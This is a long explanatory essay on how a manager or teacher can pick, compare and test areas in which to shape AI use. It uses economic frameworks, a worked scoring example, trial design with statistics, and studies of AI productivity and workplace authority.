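In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a product or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but it can also learn from complaints what the problem is. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

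Exit and voice can undermine each other. Hirschman's example was a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to explain what has gone wrong. It also has little financial reason to improve. Similarly, teachers who notice a homework assistant's bad hints could go back to paper without complaining, while the supplier collects the same fee under a three-year contract and hears mostly from satisfied users.

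Voice therefore tends to be most effective when people can leave but haven't yet, and when losing them would hurt the company. Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back were in this position in August 2025, but most people who worry about AI are not. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) describes a survey by the institute she leads at King's College London, in which 70% of respondents felt it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. One respondent pointed out that people who stop using AI may still be exposed to it, for instance at work or in their phone's software. Devlin nevertheless urges people to use their power as consumers, since "we hold the purse strings". Her survey suggests that this power is weaker than she hopes, at least for people acting alone.

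Hirschman thought that people with nowhere else to go could become especially loud critics, but loud critics do not always get their way. The health researcher Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza distinguishes between having a voice and having influence over how companies and governments design and use a technology (*AI is already here*, Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026). People who can't threaten to leave need someone else with the power to act on their complaints. The families who sued Character.AI turned to the courts, and opponents of data centres often turn to a local council that can refuse permission.

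Complaining also takes time, and everyone benefits from a fix whether or not they helped get it. So each parent at a school, for example, can reasonably hope another parent will write a letter of complaint.

### What critics can't see or do

Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the access that any software developer could buy to show that the products failed. That access was not enough to find out how the companies later fixed them. Outsiders may also struggle to settle disputes about the numbers. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. The figures differed because IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. This problem is bigger for critics of today's labs, because the labs hold the unreleased models and most of the test results.

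Critics also have to wait for somebody else to act. The researchers who found that ChatGPT for Teens was slow to alert parents could not speed up the alerts. A school that read their findings could at least tell parents the same day not to rely on the alerts.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, complains instead that critics often do the industry's advertising for it. In a 2021 essay he called this "criti-hype". Critics accept a company's boast that its technology will transform the world, but describe the transformation as a nightmare. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary whose speakers treat social media companies as able to control people's behaviour, an ability advertisers would value. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a follow-up from 2024, in which Vinsel objected that academics who say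 they care about injustice keep studying the latest fashionable technology before many people use it, and neglect what is harming people now.

Vinsel wrote the first essay before ChatGPT existed, and models have since become so capable that a critic who repeats a lab's claims about them is often right. His warning is more useful for claims about the models' effects. A lab can demonstrate that its model solves every problem in a Year 9 textbook, but that doesn't show that pupils will stop learning algebra or that they will learn it faster. A critic who predicts either outcome without observing pupils is guessing. People who run an area can easily avoid this mistake because they see the pupils every week.

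### Are insiders co-opted?

Critics answer that people who work closely with an industry come to see things its way. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. 80,000 Hours grew out of the same movement, although Wiblin is now asking the public to put pressure on those companies.

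This can happen without bribery, because people want to keep their funding, their access and their friends, and they may hope for a job at a lab one day. It can also happen on a small scale in a school. A teacher who persuaded her colleagues to adopt an AI assistant will not enjoy telling them that it made no difference.

Strict rules against such ties can exclude the people who know most about testing AI models, because they have often worked with the companies that make them. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, reports hearing about draft US rules for independent evaluators. Some versions would exclude evaluators that take money from funders with links to the labs, or that hire people who recently left a lab. Those versions might rule out METR and Apollo, which already test advanced models. These are second-hand reports of early drafts.

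The opposite charge is that critics who aren't responsible for anything never have to face the trade-offs. A critic can demand that ChatGPT alert parents sooner, raise fewer false alarms and give teenagers complete privacy, without noticing that these demands conflict. Whoever sets the threshold for alerts has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and what to do about a teenager who has confided in a chatbot because home is not safe.

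This is a good reason for critics to talk to people who run things, but a poor reason to ignore the critics. A parent whose child came to harm doesn't owe OpenAI a design for a better alert. People who face trade-offs every day can also become too comfortable with them, especially if someone else suffers the consequences.

In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) found strong negative feeling about AI in many research communities, and feared that the people best able to guide it would "view it as a lost cause and sit out that process". They ask scientists to push for a more ethical industry and document harmful uses, but also to use AI responsibly themselves and prepare institutions such as universities for its effects. Their list shows that these activities are compatible, but they don't offer evidence that people who do all four achieve more than those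 who only criticise.

### Criticising and running an area together

Judging by these cases, criticism is most likely to work when it asks for a specific change from someone who has the authority to make it, and when ignoring it would lose that person sales or votes, or get them sued. It also helps if outsiders can measure the fault and measure it again later. The complaint about ChatGPT's alerts meets this standard fairly well, because OpenAI controls the alerts and researchers can time them with test accounts. A demand that AI companies "be more responsible" meets it poorly, because it doesn't ask for a specific change. These are only a handful of cases, though, and people are more likely to write about campaigns that worked than about the many complaints that nobody answered.

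Someone who runs an area is well placed to make complaints of the first kind. Suppose the head of maths finds that the homework assistant keeps giving wrong hints about negative numbers. She can save dated examples, remove anything that identifies a pupil, and send them to the supplier with a deadline after which she will share them with other schools. She can also ask the district to renew the contract only if the supplier fixes the problem. Meanwhile, she can set the negative-number exercises on paper so her pupils don't have to wait for the fix.

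But once her pupils do negative numbers on paper, she will stop seeing the wrong hints and may forget to complain about them, while pupils in other schools still get them. She should therefore report the problem before she works around it, and keep a few test questions to try whenever the supplier updates the product. She should also check whether the contract limits what she can publish, and mention any free licences when she does publish.

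Combining outside criticism with helping to shape a product doesn't suit everyone. Parents with no say over a product can only criticise it or stop using it. A teacher who believes no chatbot belongs in her classroom should argue against it, and would weaken her case by volunteering to run the pilot. Someone whose main worry is the race to superintelligence will not slow it down by improving homework, and may do better with one of Wiblin's projects, though she can still write to her representative as well as teach negative numbers.

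## What makes an area worth choosing?

A head of maths who wants her pupils to use AI better could rewrite the homework assistant's instructions, change how her department marks homework, teach her colleagues to spot copied answers, or lobby the district for a better contract. She probably has time for only one of these this term, and eight criteria can help her choose.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Example |
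|---|---|---|
| Size of the stakes | If this worked, how many people would benefit, and how much? | Passes: a check on the drug doses an AI tool suggests. Fails: whether the assistant greets pupils by name |
| Decision authority | Can I make this change, and stop it, without someone else's permission? | Fails: what a pupil's own ChatGPT account does at home |
| Local knowledge | Do I know something relevant that the lab and the supplier don't? | Passes: which method these pupils learned for solving equations |
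| Ease of change | Do we have the time, money and goodwill for it? | Passes: a new system prompt. Fails: leaving a three-year contract in its first month |
| Added share | What would happen if I did nothing? | Fails: building a feature that the supplier will release next week |
| Visible results | How soon would I know if it had failed? | Passes: a short test without the assistant every half-term |
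| Reversibility | If it goes badly, what would it cost to go back? | Fails: dismissing the only staff who can do the job without AI |
| Lasting or spreading | Will it survive the next model or my departure, and could others copy it? | Fails: a clever prompt that only one teacher understands |

Few areas do well on all eight criteria. People and organisations often have little authority in areas where the stakes are high, and the easiest changes are often ones that somebody else would soon have made.

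### Stakes and added share

In 2005 a BBC journalist worried about Britain's electricity supply told readers to unplug their phone chargers when not using them. The physicist David MacKay measured some chargers and estimated that if everyone in Britain did this, they would cut their energy use by at most 0.01%. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by 80,000 Hours, retells the story and calculates that insulating a house saves more than 900 times as much energy. People tend to miss such differences unless they use numbers. In one well-known study, people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000.

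It is worth writing down a rough estimate of how many people a change would affect, how much, and for how long. Without one, a law firm could easily spend a month improving the tone of its internal chatbot while nobody checks the case citations in the firm's court filings.

The estimate should leave out whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose the head of maths spends September getting the assistant to give better hints, and the school has a three-year contract covering nine terms. If the supplier would have made the same improvement in January, her work accounts for only one of the nine terms of better hints. That may still be worth an afternoon, but it isn't worth a whole term's spare time.

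### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* offers a more formal way to combine considerations like these. It is meant for people choosing between causes such as global health and climate change, who want to know how much good one more unit of resources would do. The unit can be a dollar or, as *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out, an hour of a researcher's time. This is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three fractions:

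good done / extra resource = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra resource)

The first fraction is the problem's importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale. The second is its tractability, or solvability, and the third is its neglectedness. Multiplying the three fractions cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each is on the bottom of one fraction and the top of the next. The result is good done per extra resource.

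For example, suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 50 units of good, and that 10% more effort would solve another 2% of it, or 0.2% for each 1% of extra effort. If people already spend 1,000 hours a year on the problem, one more hour is a 0.1% increase and does 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 unit of good. If they already spent 100,000 hours a year on it, and the other two factors stayed the same, an extra hour would do a hundredth as much good.

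80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold increase, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. It warns that the results are very imprecise and treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call.

The formula is useful for comparing whole causes because people can look up how much is spent on each, and the amounts can differ enormously. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending on factory farming at under $100 million. The formula is much less useful for one person's choice at work, because often nobody has spent any time on the problem yet, and an increase from zero hours to five can't be expressed as a percentage.

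The neglectedness factor also relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra hour tends to achieve less than the one before because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours expects this in broad fields but thinks increasing returns are more likely inside organisations. For example, if only one of six maths teachers enforces a homework rule, pupils will treat it as her personal quirk, so the fourth teacher to join in may make more difference than the first.

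The formula also counts every hour as equal, although an hour from the head of maths, who can change the rule, is worth far more than one from a visitor who can't. 80,000 Hours accounts for this by adding a personal fit score of up to four points, which can multiply the result by a hundred. It also warns that people can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. This is a serious risk when the person drawing the boundary already has a favourite project.

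Since the middle terms cancel, the head of maths doesn't need to know what percentage of "the homework problem" she would solve. She can estimate directly what a change would do for her pupils, how likely it is to work and how many hours it would take. 80,000 Hours itself considers a direct comparison sensible when there is evidence about what past efforts achieved and the options share an outcome. The neglectedness factor is still a useful reminder to ask who else is already working on the problem.

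### Who has the authority

For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires to ask twelve senior decision makers in North America and Europe how far they could influence their institutions. The researchers presented the answers as portraits of fictional people, including a senator, a rabbi and a data science executive, but kept the real quotations. They report that most respondents felt able to change their organisations, even ones as bound by tradition as a national senate and a large congregation. During the pandemic, for example, the rabbi had to rethink centuries of tradition within days as services moved online.

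This is weak evidence that people in organisations have room to act. The researchers picked respondents who held considerable power and who, unsurprisingly, felt powerful. The study also mostly records how they felt rather than what they had changed. Some of the portraits fit the summary badly. The senator reports little influence over the people he works with, and a policymaker at an AI research institute reports minimal influence there. The paper includes only ten of the twelve promised portraits.

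Twelve people would be too few to give a reliable estimate even if the researchers had chosen them at random. If eight of the twelve said they could change their organisation, the true share among all such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. Mackenzie and colleagues accept that their findings may not generalise, and say they wanted detail about individuals. Someone who wants to know how much authority she has would learn more by finding out who approved the last change like the one she wants to make.

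An organisation can also take authority away from its staff when it introduces AI. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about systems they used regularly. The doctors kept the final say, so software might flag something on a scan, but a radiologist decided what it was. The bankers had lost that authority to software that approved or refused each loan, and they had to explain the result to the customer, often without knowing the reason. One could only apologise when the software approved one of two friends in very similar situations and denied the other. Even the two bankers who managed branches had few ways to tell the system that a bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster.

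The third group worked with software that assigned shifts or recommended decisions. They could sometimes depart from it, but only those who did had to justify their decisions. A recruiting director said the AI recommendation became the starting point unless someone had a very strong reason to object.

Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes that the system has partly or fully decided. They recommend that organisations ask, before introducing AI, where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what those workers will need as a result. The study can't show that the AI's role caused the differences it found, because the examples of each role came mostly from a single industry. The interviews also took place in 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence about loan and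 scheduling software than about the latest AI agents.

The questions are still worth asking about a candidate area. A homework assistant that only gives hints leaves the teacher in the doctors' position. If it also awards grades that she can't change, she is in the bankers' position, and parents who dispute a grade will come to her.

### What the people doing the work want

People who choose an area often have authority over other people's work, and a change those workers dislike will be harder to make and less likely to last. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), workers rated how much they would want AI to do a familiar task for them if it could do it completely.

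The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but only about 7% averaged 4 or more, so support was mostly moderate. The most common reason workers gave was freeing up time for more valuable work. Attitudes varied a lot between sectors. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and several people welcomed help with tedious steps but wanted to create the work themselves.

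The researchers also asked 52 AI experts how well AI could do each task, and sorted the tasks into four groups.

| | AI could do it | AI could not yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers wanted AI to do it | "Green light" | Research opportunity |
| Workers did not want AI to do it | "Red light" | Low priority |

What workers wanted was only weakly correlated (0.17) with what AI could do. A manager choosing a first area would do well to start with a green-light task. She could still choose a red-light task, but she should expect resistance and find out why. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their jobs.

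The experts rated AI as it was in early 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Many of the research opportunities have probably become green-light tasks. But many low-priority tasks will have become red-light ones, so managers can now automate more of the work that people want to keep.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have misjudged what AI could do, or held back honest answers because they feared for their jobs. The head of maths also can't learn from a national survey what her own colleagues want, but she can ask them the same question in ten minutes. Looking at who already uses AI would be a poor substitute, because the ten occupations where workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use in the Claude records that the researchers compared with their survey.

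Other people's wishes count as well as the staff's. Teachers might be happy to let AI write end-of-year reports, for example, while parents might want to hear from someone who knows their child.

### Where to draw the boundary

In 1962, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described "nearly decomposable" systems, which divide into groups whose members affect each other strongly but affect other groups only weakly. This idea helps with deciding what belongs inside an area.

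Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles all start at different temperatures. Within a few hours, the cubicles in each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will take days to even out. Someone can therefore study one room over those few hours and almost ignore the others. Over longer periods the other rooms matter, but only through their overall temperature.

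A sensible boundary for an area separates things that have little effect on each other. Year 9 maths homework and Year 9 maths lessons belong together, because pupils who skip the practice at home will struggle in class the next day. History homework can usually stay outside. If the head of maths tried a new rule in one class whose pupils swap answers with another class on the bus, the rule would affect both classes, and she would find it hard to tell whether it had worked.

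Simon's building lets in no heat from outside, but a lab can change conditions in every school on the same day by updating a model. A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore unreliable, even with a well-drawn boundary. Scared Straight, a US programme that 80,000 Hours discusses, showed young offenders what life in jail was like to frighten them out of crime. They committed fewer crimes afterwards, so the programme appeared to work. But crime fell further among similar young people who had not taken part, so Scared Straight probably increased crime. A parallel class that keeps the old rules for a term would help the head of maths avoid this mistake, provided pupils in the two classes have little contact with each other.

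### Small wins or deeper changes

A small area is easier to change, but more may be at stake in a large one. The psychologist Karl Weick argued for starting small in *Small Wins* (1984), where he defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". He thought people who describe a social problem at its full size often become too agitated or helpless to think clearly about it. With a smaller problem, they can see what caused what, and a success brings allies and resources for the next attempt.

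One of his examples is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Ruckelshaus had a mandate to clean up every part of the environment, but he began with water pollution because he found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him sue cities over it. He announced five lawsuits on the agency's first day, and the quick progress led to further successes.

Weick also argued that small wins are hard to undo, and illustrated this with a story about counting a thousand sheets of paper when any interruption makes you lose count. If you count them in one go, you may have to recount as many as 999 sheets after an interruption. If you put them in stacks of 100 as you go, you have to recount at most nine stacks and 99 loose sheets, or 108 items. Similarly, a school that finishes its Year 9 homework rules keeps them if the head teacher leaves, but may get nothing from a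 half-written AI strategy.

Weick chose successful examples, so they don't show how often small wins lead to larger change. He admitted that small wins rarely form a series of steps towards a chosen goal, because each one changes the situation for the next. His best numbers come from a study of five DuPont rayon plants, where minor technical changes accounted for over two-thirds of the fall in production costs between 1929 and 1960. But minor improvements had nearly run out 10 to 15 years after a major change. Weick noted that the minor changes may have depended on the major ones.

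Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who studied complex systems, ranked twelve "leverage points", or places to intervene in a system. Numbers such as taxes and standards came last, information flows and rules came higher, and goals and ways of thinking were near the top. According to the Donella Meadows Project, changes further up the list are more fundamental and more likely to have large and lasting effects. In its example, a fishery that aims to keep fish stocks healthy behaves very differently from one that aims to catch as much as possible. Meadows based the ranking on experience and did not test it. She also warned that systems resist changes near the top more strongly.

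All these levels exist in a homework assistant. Requiring four hints instead of two before a full solution changes a number. Showing teachers how often pupils ask for the answer changes an information flow. Neither will achieve much if homework marks count towards pupils' grades, because pupils then have a strong reason to get the right answer by any means. The head of maths could stop counting homework and count a short test taken without the assistant. This would change the goal of homework from collecting marks to practising for the test.

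That is a deep change in Meadows's sense, but it affects only one subject in one year group, so it could also be one of Weick's small wins. Weick was mostly concerned with how much people take on at once, and Meadows with which part of the system they change. A good area is often small enough to manage but includes a rule or goal that its owner can change. Such a change is also more likely to last, since the test would still work after the next model update. Other departments could copy it without buying anything. If the head of maths needs permission to change the grading, she could begin by counting how often pupils ask for answers and use the figures to support her request.

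### When to act

David Collingridge described the main problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review) attributes this to people and institutions that have adjusted to the technology and have an interest in keeping it.

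The same can happen in one school. In the assistant's first week, nobody knows how it will affect pupils' algebra. Two years later the effect may be obvious, but by then teachers have planned their lessons around the assistant and thrown out the old worksheets.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma. The problem is certainly less severe in a small area with quick results, where a half-term test can reveal a fault before anyone has reorganised much. Slower effects are harder to notice. If pupils gradually lose patience for difficult problems, their teachers may not see it for years.

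Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later, which is why reversibility is one of the criteria. The school could keep its worksheets and sign for one year instead of three. It would have to store the worksheets and might lose a discount, so these precautions make most sense when the stakes are high and nobody knows what the effects will be. Changes outside the software can also make a decision hard to reverse. A company that replaces its call centre staff with a chatbot can cancel the chatbot in a day, but may need months to hire and train people who know its customers' problems.

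Change sometimes becomes easy again. The pandemic gave the rabbi in the study by Mackenzie and colleagues an opening he would not have had in a normal year. OpenAI's decision to retire Custom GPTs was a nuisance for teachers who had built homework helpers with them, but those who had to move their instructions anyway could improve them with little extra work. Contract renewals and new school years create similar openings. If the assistant's contract is up for renewal in March and the marking policy can wait until September, the head of maths should probably talk to the district first.

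## How can candidate areas be compared, tried and dropped?

Several areas may pass the eight criteria, but a head of maths with a couple of free hours a week still has to pick one. A rough calculation can help her pick, and a small trial can then show her whether to carry on.

### A worked comparison

This example is invented, including all of its numbers. The head of maths is responsible for 400 pupils in a school of 1,200, and she is considering four projects. She could set up a homework tutor that gives hints, have AI draft feedback that a teacher checks before pupils see it, campaign for a school-wide rule that pupils try a problem before they ask AI, or train her colleagues. She measures benefit in extra hours of useful practice per pupil over the year, and scores each project like this:

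score = people affected × benefit each × chance of success × added share ÷ her hours of work

The added share leaves out what would have happened anyway, so the score is the number of extra pupil-hours of practice she can expect for each hour she puts in.

| Project | People | Benefit each | Chance of success | Added share | Her hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-giving tutor | 400 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 80 | 4.8 |
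| Checked AI feedback | 400 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 1.67 |
| School-wide rule | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 120 | 1.35 |
| Teacher training | 400 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 100 | 1.12 |

The tutor has the highest score by a wide margin. But suppose she emails the supplier and learns that it will soon make hints the default for every school. Most of the benefit will now come without her help, so the tutor's added share falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Its score drops to 1.2, which puts it third, and checked feedback moves into first place.

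She doesn't need to know the new added share exactly. The tutor stays ahead of checked feedback as long as its added share is above about 0.28, so she only has to decide whether the supplier is likely to deliver more than 72% of the benefit by itself. Break-even points like this are worth looking for before anyone spends time on a more precise estimate.

### What the scores leave out

All these numbers are guesses, and small changes to them can reorder the last three projects. If the school-wide rule had a 40% chance of success instead of 30%, it would score 1.8 and overtake checked feedback. She should treat those three as roughly tied, and perhaps ask the head teacher how likely the rule is to be approved.

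A score per hour also favours short projects. The rule would produce 162 pupil-hours of practice in total, while checked feedback would produce only 100. If she has 120 hours and no good use for the 60 hours that feedback would leave, the rule is the better choice despite its lower score.

The formula leaves out the harm that failure often causes. Suppose checked feedback has a 20% chance of misleading pupils, so that each loses an hour of practice. The expected benefit per pupil falls from 0.5 hours to 0.3, and the project's score falls from 1.67 to 1.0, the lowest of the four. Some harms shouldn't be included in the sum at all. If a project would expose pupils' private information, she should fix that or reject the project, however well it scores.

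An average can also hide who benefits. An average of two extra hours per pupil could mean four hours for the half who have a laptop and a quiet room, and none for the rest. And the formula doesn't include what pupils, parents and teachers want, so she should ask them before she calculates anything.

### Is it best to start where little can go wrong?

Drawing on 25 months at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, Mao, Kapus and colleagues (2026) conclude in *WhatsCode* that starting in compliance work, where mistakes can be serious, leads to better adoption of AI than starting with low-risk uses. People who introduce AI at work often hear the opposite advice, to begin with something unimportant. For the head of maths, that might mean trying AI feedback on a quiz that nobody records.

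WhatsApp's engineers have to show that their code meets many privacy requirements, such as never recording a message's sender and receiver together. Different teams had worded the same requirement differently, and people had to match each version to an automated check by hand. In 2023 WhatsCode, an AI system built by Mao and colleagues, began proposing matches for a person to review. The share of requirements with an automated check rose from 15% to 53%. The team then extended the system to other coding work, and by 2025 about 20% of WhatsApp's engineers used it each week. Mao and colleagues think it spread because the first problem was slow and tedious, so people noticed the improvement and those responsible for the bottleneck became advocates.

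This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. No part of WhatsApp started with low-risk work, so there is nothing to compare against, and the models improved greatly over those 25 months. Mao and colleagues work for Meta, and they acknowledge that they chose uses with a clear need and a good prospect of working. The rise to 53% measures requirements matched to a check, not privacy problems prevented.

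The case fits the usual advice better than it first appears to. Privacy mattered a great deal, but a reviewer could reject a bad match before it took effect. The main danger was that a reviewer would approve a bad match, making it look as if a requirement had been checked when it hadn't. The head of maths could likewise reasonably choose a problem that people care about, provided someone can catch and undo the AI's mistakes.

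Deciding who will catch the AI's mistakes also helps. When a dedicated team reviewed one type of code fix, engineers accepted 83% of the AI's unedited proposals. When WhatsApp spread the reviews of another type among code owners across the organisation, they accepted 31%, partly because people ignored the proposals. The two types of fix may have differed in difficulty, so the reviewing arrangements may not explain the whole gap. Still, a plan that names a person and a time, such as "Mr Khan checks the Year 9 comments on Tuesdays", is safer than one that leaves the checking to teachers in general.

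### Making a vague aim measurable

The head of maths wants "better feedback", which she can't measure until she decides what it means. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to do this. An organisation first talks to the people who will use the AI, be responsible for it or be affected by it, and asks what matters to them. It then turns each concern into a construct, a precisely defined property or outcome, and lists observable signs of it. It records the results in a short document called a context brief, along with the workflow, the constraints, the decisions that depend on the evidence and any remaining uncertainties.

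Their example is a hypothetical rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. Managers worry that staff will depend on the tool too much, so the construct is over-reliance. The brief also describes how this might happen, with recruiters who are short of time accepting the top-ranked candidates by default. That suggests measures such as how often recruiters override a ranking and whether they read the AI's summary before the application itself.

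The head of maths could treat her own project in the same way.

| Concern | What she means by it | What she could observe |
|---|---|---|
| "Do pupils learn from the comments?" | Pupils stop making a mistake after a comment points it out | Marks on five similar questions, on paper, a week later |
| "Does it really save time?" | Less total teacher time per set of homework | Minutes spent marking, checking and correcting, written down the same day |
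| "Will teachers stop reading the homework?" | Teachers approve comments without checking them | How many deliberately wrong comments they catch before pupils see them |

Holmes and colleagues also separate questions that a computer test can answer from those that need observation in real use. She could find out in an afternoon whether the AI catches the errors in fifty old pieces of homework, but she would have to try it in real use to learn whether a tired teacher notices the AI's mistakes at the end of a long day.

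The rail example is invented, so it doesn't show that organisations make better decisions this way. The process also needs accurate records and people skilled at drawing out what staff know but have never written down. Holmes and colleagues accept that many organisations lack both. A one-page brief may be enough for a single department.

### Running a small trial

A useful trial has a baseline, a comparison group, one main measure, an end date and a result that would end the project. Suppose the head of maths tries checked AI feedback with six Year 9 classes.

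For the first four weeks of term, teachers mark as usual and every class takes the five-question paper test. From this baseline, she can see which classes usually do better and how much their averages change from week to week.

Each week for the next eight weeks, she picks three of the six classes by lot to get the AI-drafted comments, and the other three get ordinary marking. All six take the same test a week later. Because the comparison group does the same homework in the same week, the effect of a hard topic or a model update is unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the feedback. Pupils may carry good habits from an AI week into an ordinary one, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. The tests should be marked by someone who doesn't know which classes got which comments.

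After eight weeks she has 24 class averages for each kind of feedback. Suppose a class's average typically differs by 0.4 of a mark from what she would expect. The standard error, the typical size of a difference due to luck, is then 0.4 × √(1/24 + 1/24), or about 0.12 of a mark. A gain of a quarter of a mark would be about twice that, so it would probably be real. After one week, with three class averages for each kind of feedback, the standard error would be 0.33, so even a promising result would be very weak evidence.

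She needs one main measure because a person with many measures can nearly always find one that improved. If the feedback had no effect and she tested 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, she would have a 64% chance of at least one false success. Researchers have the same problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, counted 187 different markers of productivity, although a typical study used only five. Even a single outcome can give several success rates. WhatsApp's engineers considered 632 AI-generated changes for one type of fix and accepted 40% without edits, or 89% including those that a person had improved. The rate is 83% if the edited changes and duplicates are left out.

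The measure should also be as close as possible to the final aim. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, work piled up at code review, which took longer and found more changes that needed revision. Similarly, a maths department that counted comments per hour could overestimate the benefit, because comments are only useful if pupils read them and learn from them.

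Finally, she writes down in advance what would end the project. For instance, she might drop it if pupils' marks in the AI weeks are less than a quarter of a mark higher by the last week of term. If the project's main aim is to save time, she should make time the main measure and use the test to check that learning hasn't suffered. She should also set a limit on harm that applies throughout, and stop at once if, say, more than one in fifty comments reaches pupils with a mathematical error.

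### Why not just ask people whether it helped?

A trial takes much more work than asking six teachers what they think, but a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, showed how wrong such impressions can be. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI would be allowed for each task.

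| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI helped, even after weeks of using it. The 19% figure is based on times they reported themselves for each task. The head of maths would therefore do better to have teachers record their time on the day and make the comparison herself, because a general impression at the end of term is much less reliable.

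The trial also shows why baselines are useful. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the AI group had by chance been assigned slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues could correct for this only because they had the developers' predictions from before the random assignment.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. It was measured with early-2025 tools and experts working on large projects they knew extremely well. METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the original developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones were an estimated 4% faster, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, by November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving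 its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the acceleration.

The repeat experiment was harder to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the missing tasks were those where AI would have helped most. A school should therefore run its trial early, while teachers are still willing to mark without AI for comparison.

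If it is too late for that, people can compare two versions of the AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave all participants the same programming task and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A school can use this method to find out whether an upgrade is worth paying for, but not whether it needed the product at all.

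Surveys are cheap and can reveal what a test won't, such as teachers' dread of the new routine. But people asked about AI tend to think of speed, which can differ a lot from value. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

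One reason for the gap is that people change what they do when AI speeds up part of their work. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) describes an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for code, so she writes four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would once have taken twelve hours, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. It can be far below the higher figure when AI makes a task so quick that people do it even though they hardly need the result. A teacher who makes eight worksheets in the time she used to spend on four has saved time only if her pupils needed the extra four.

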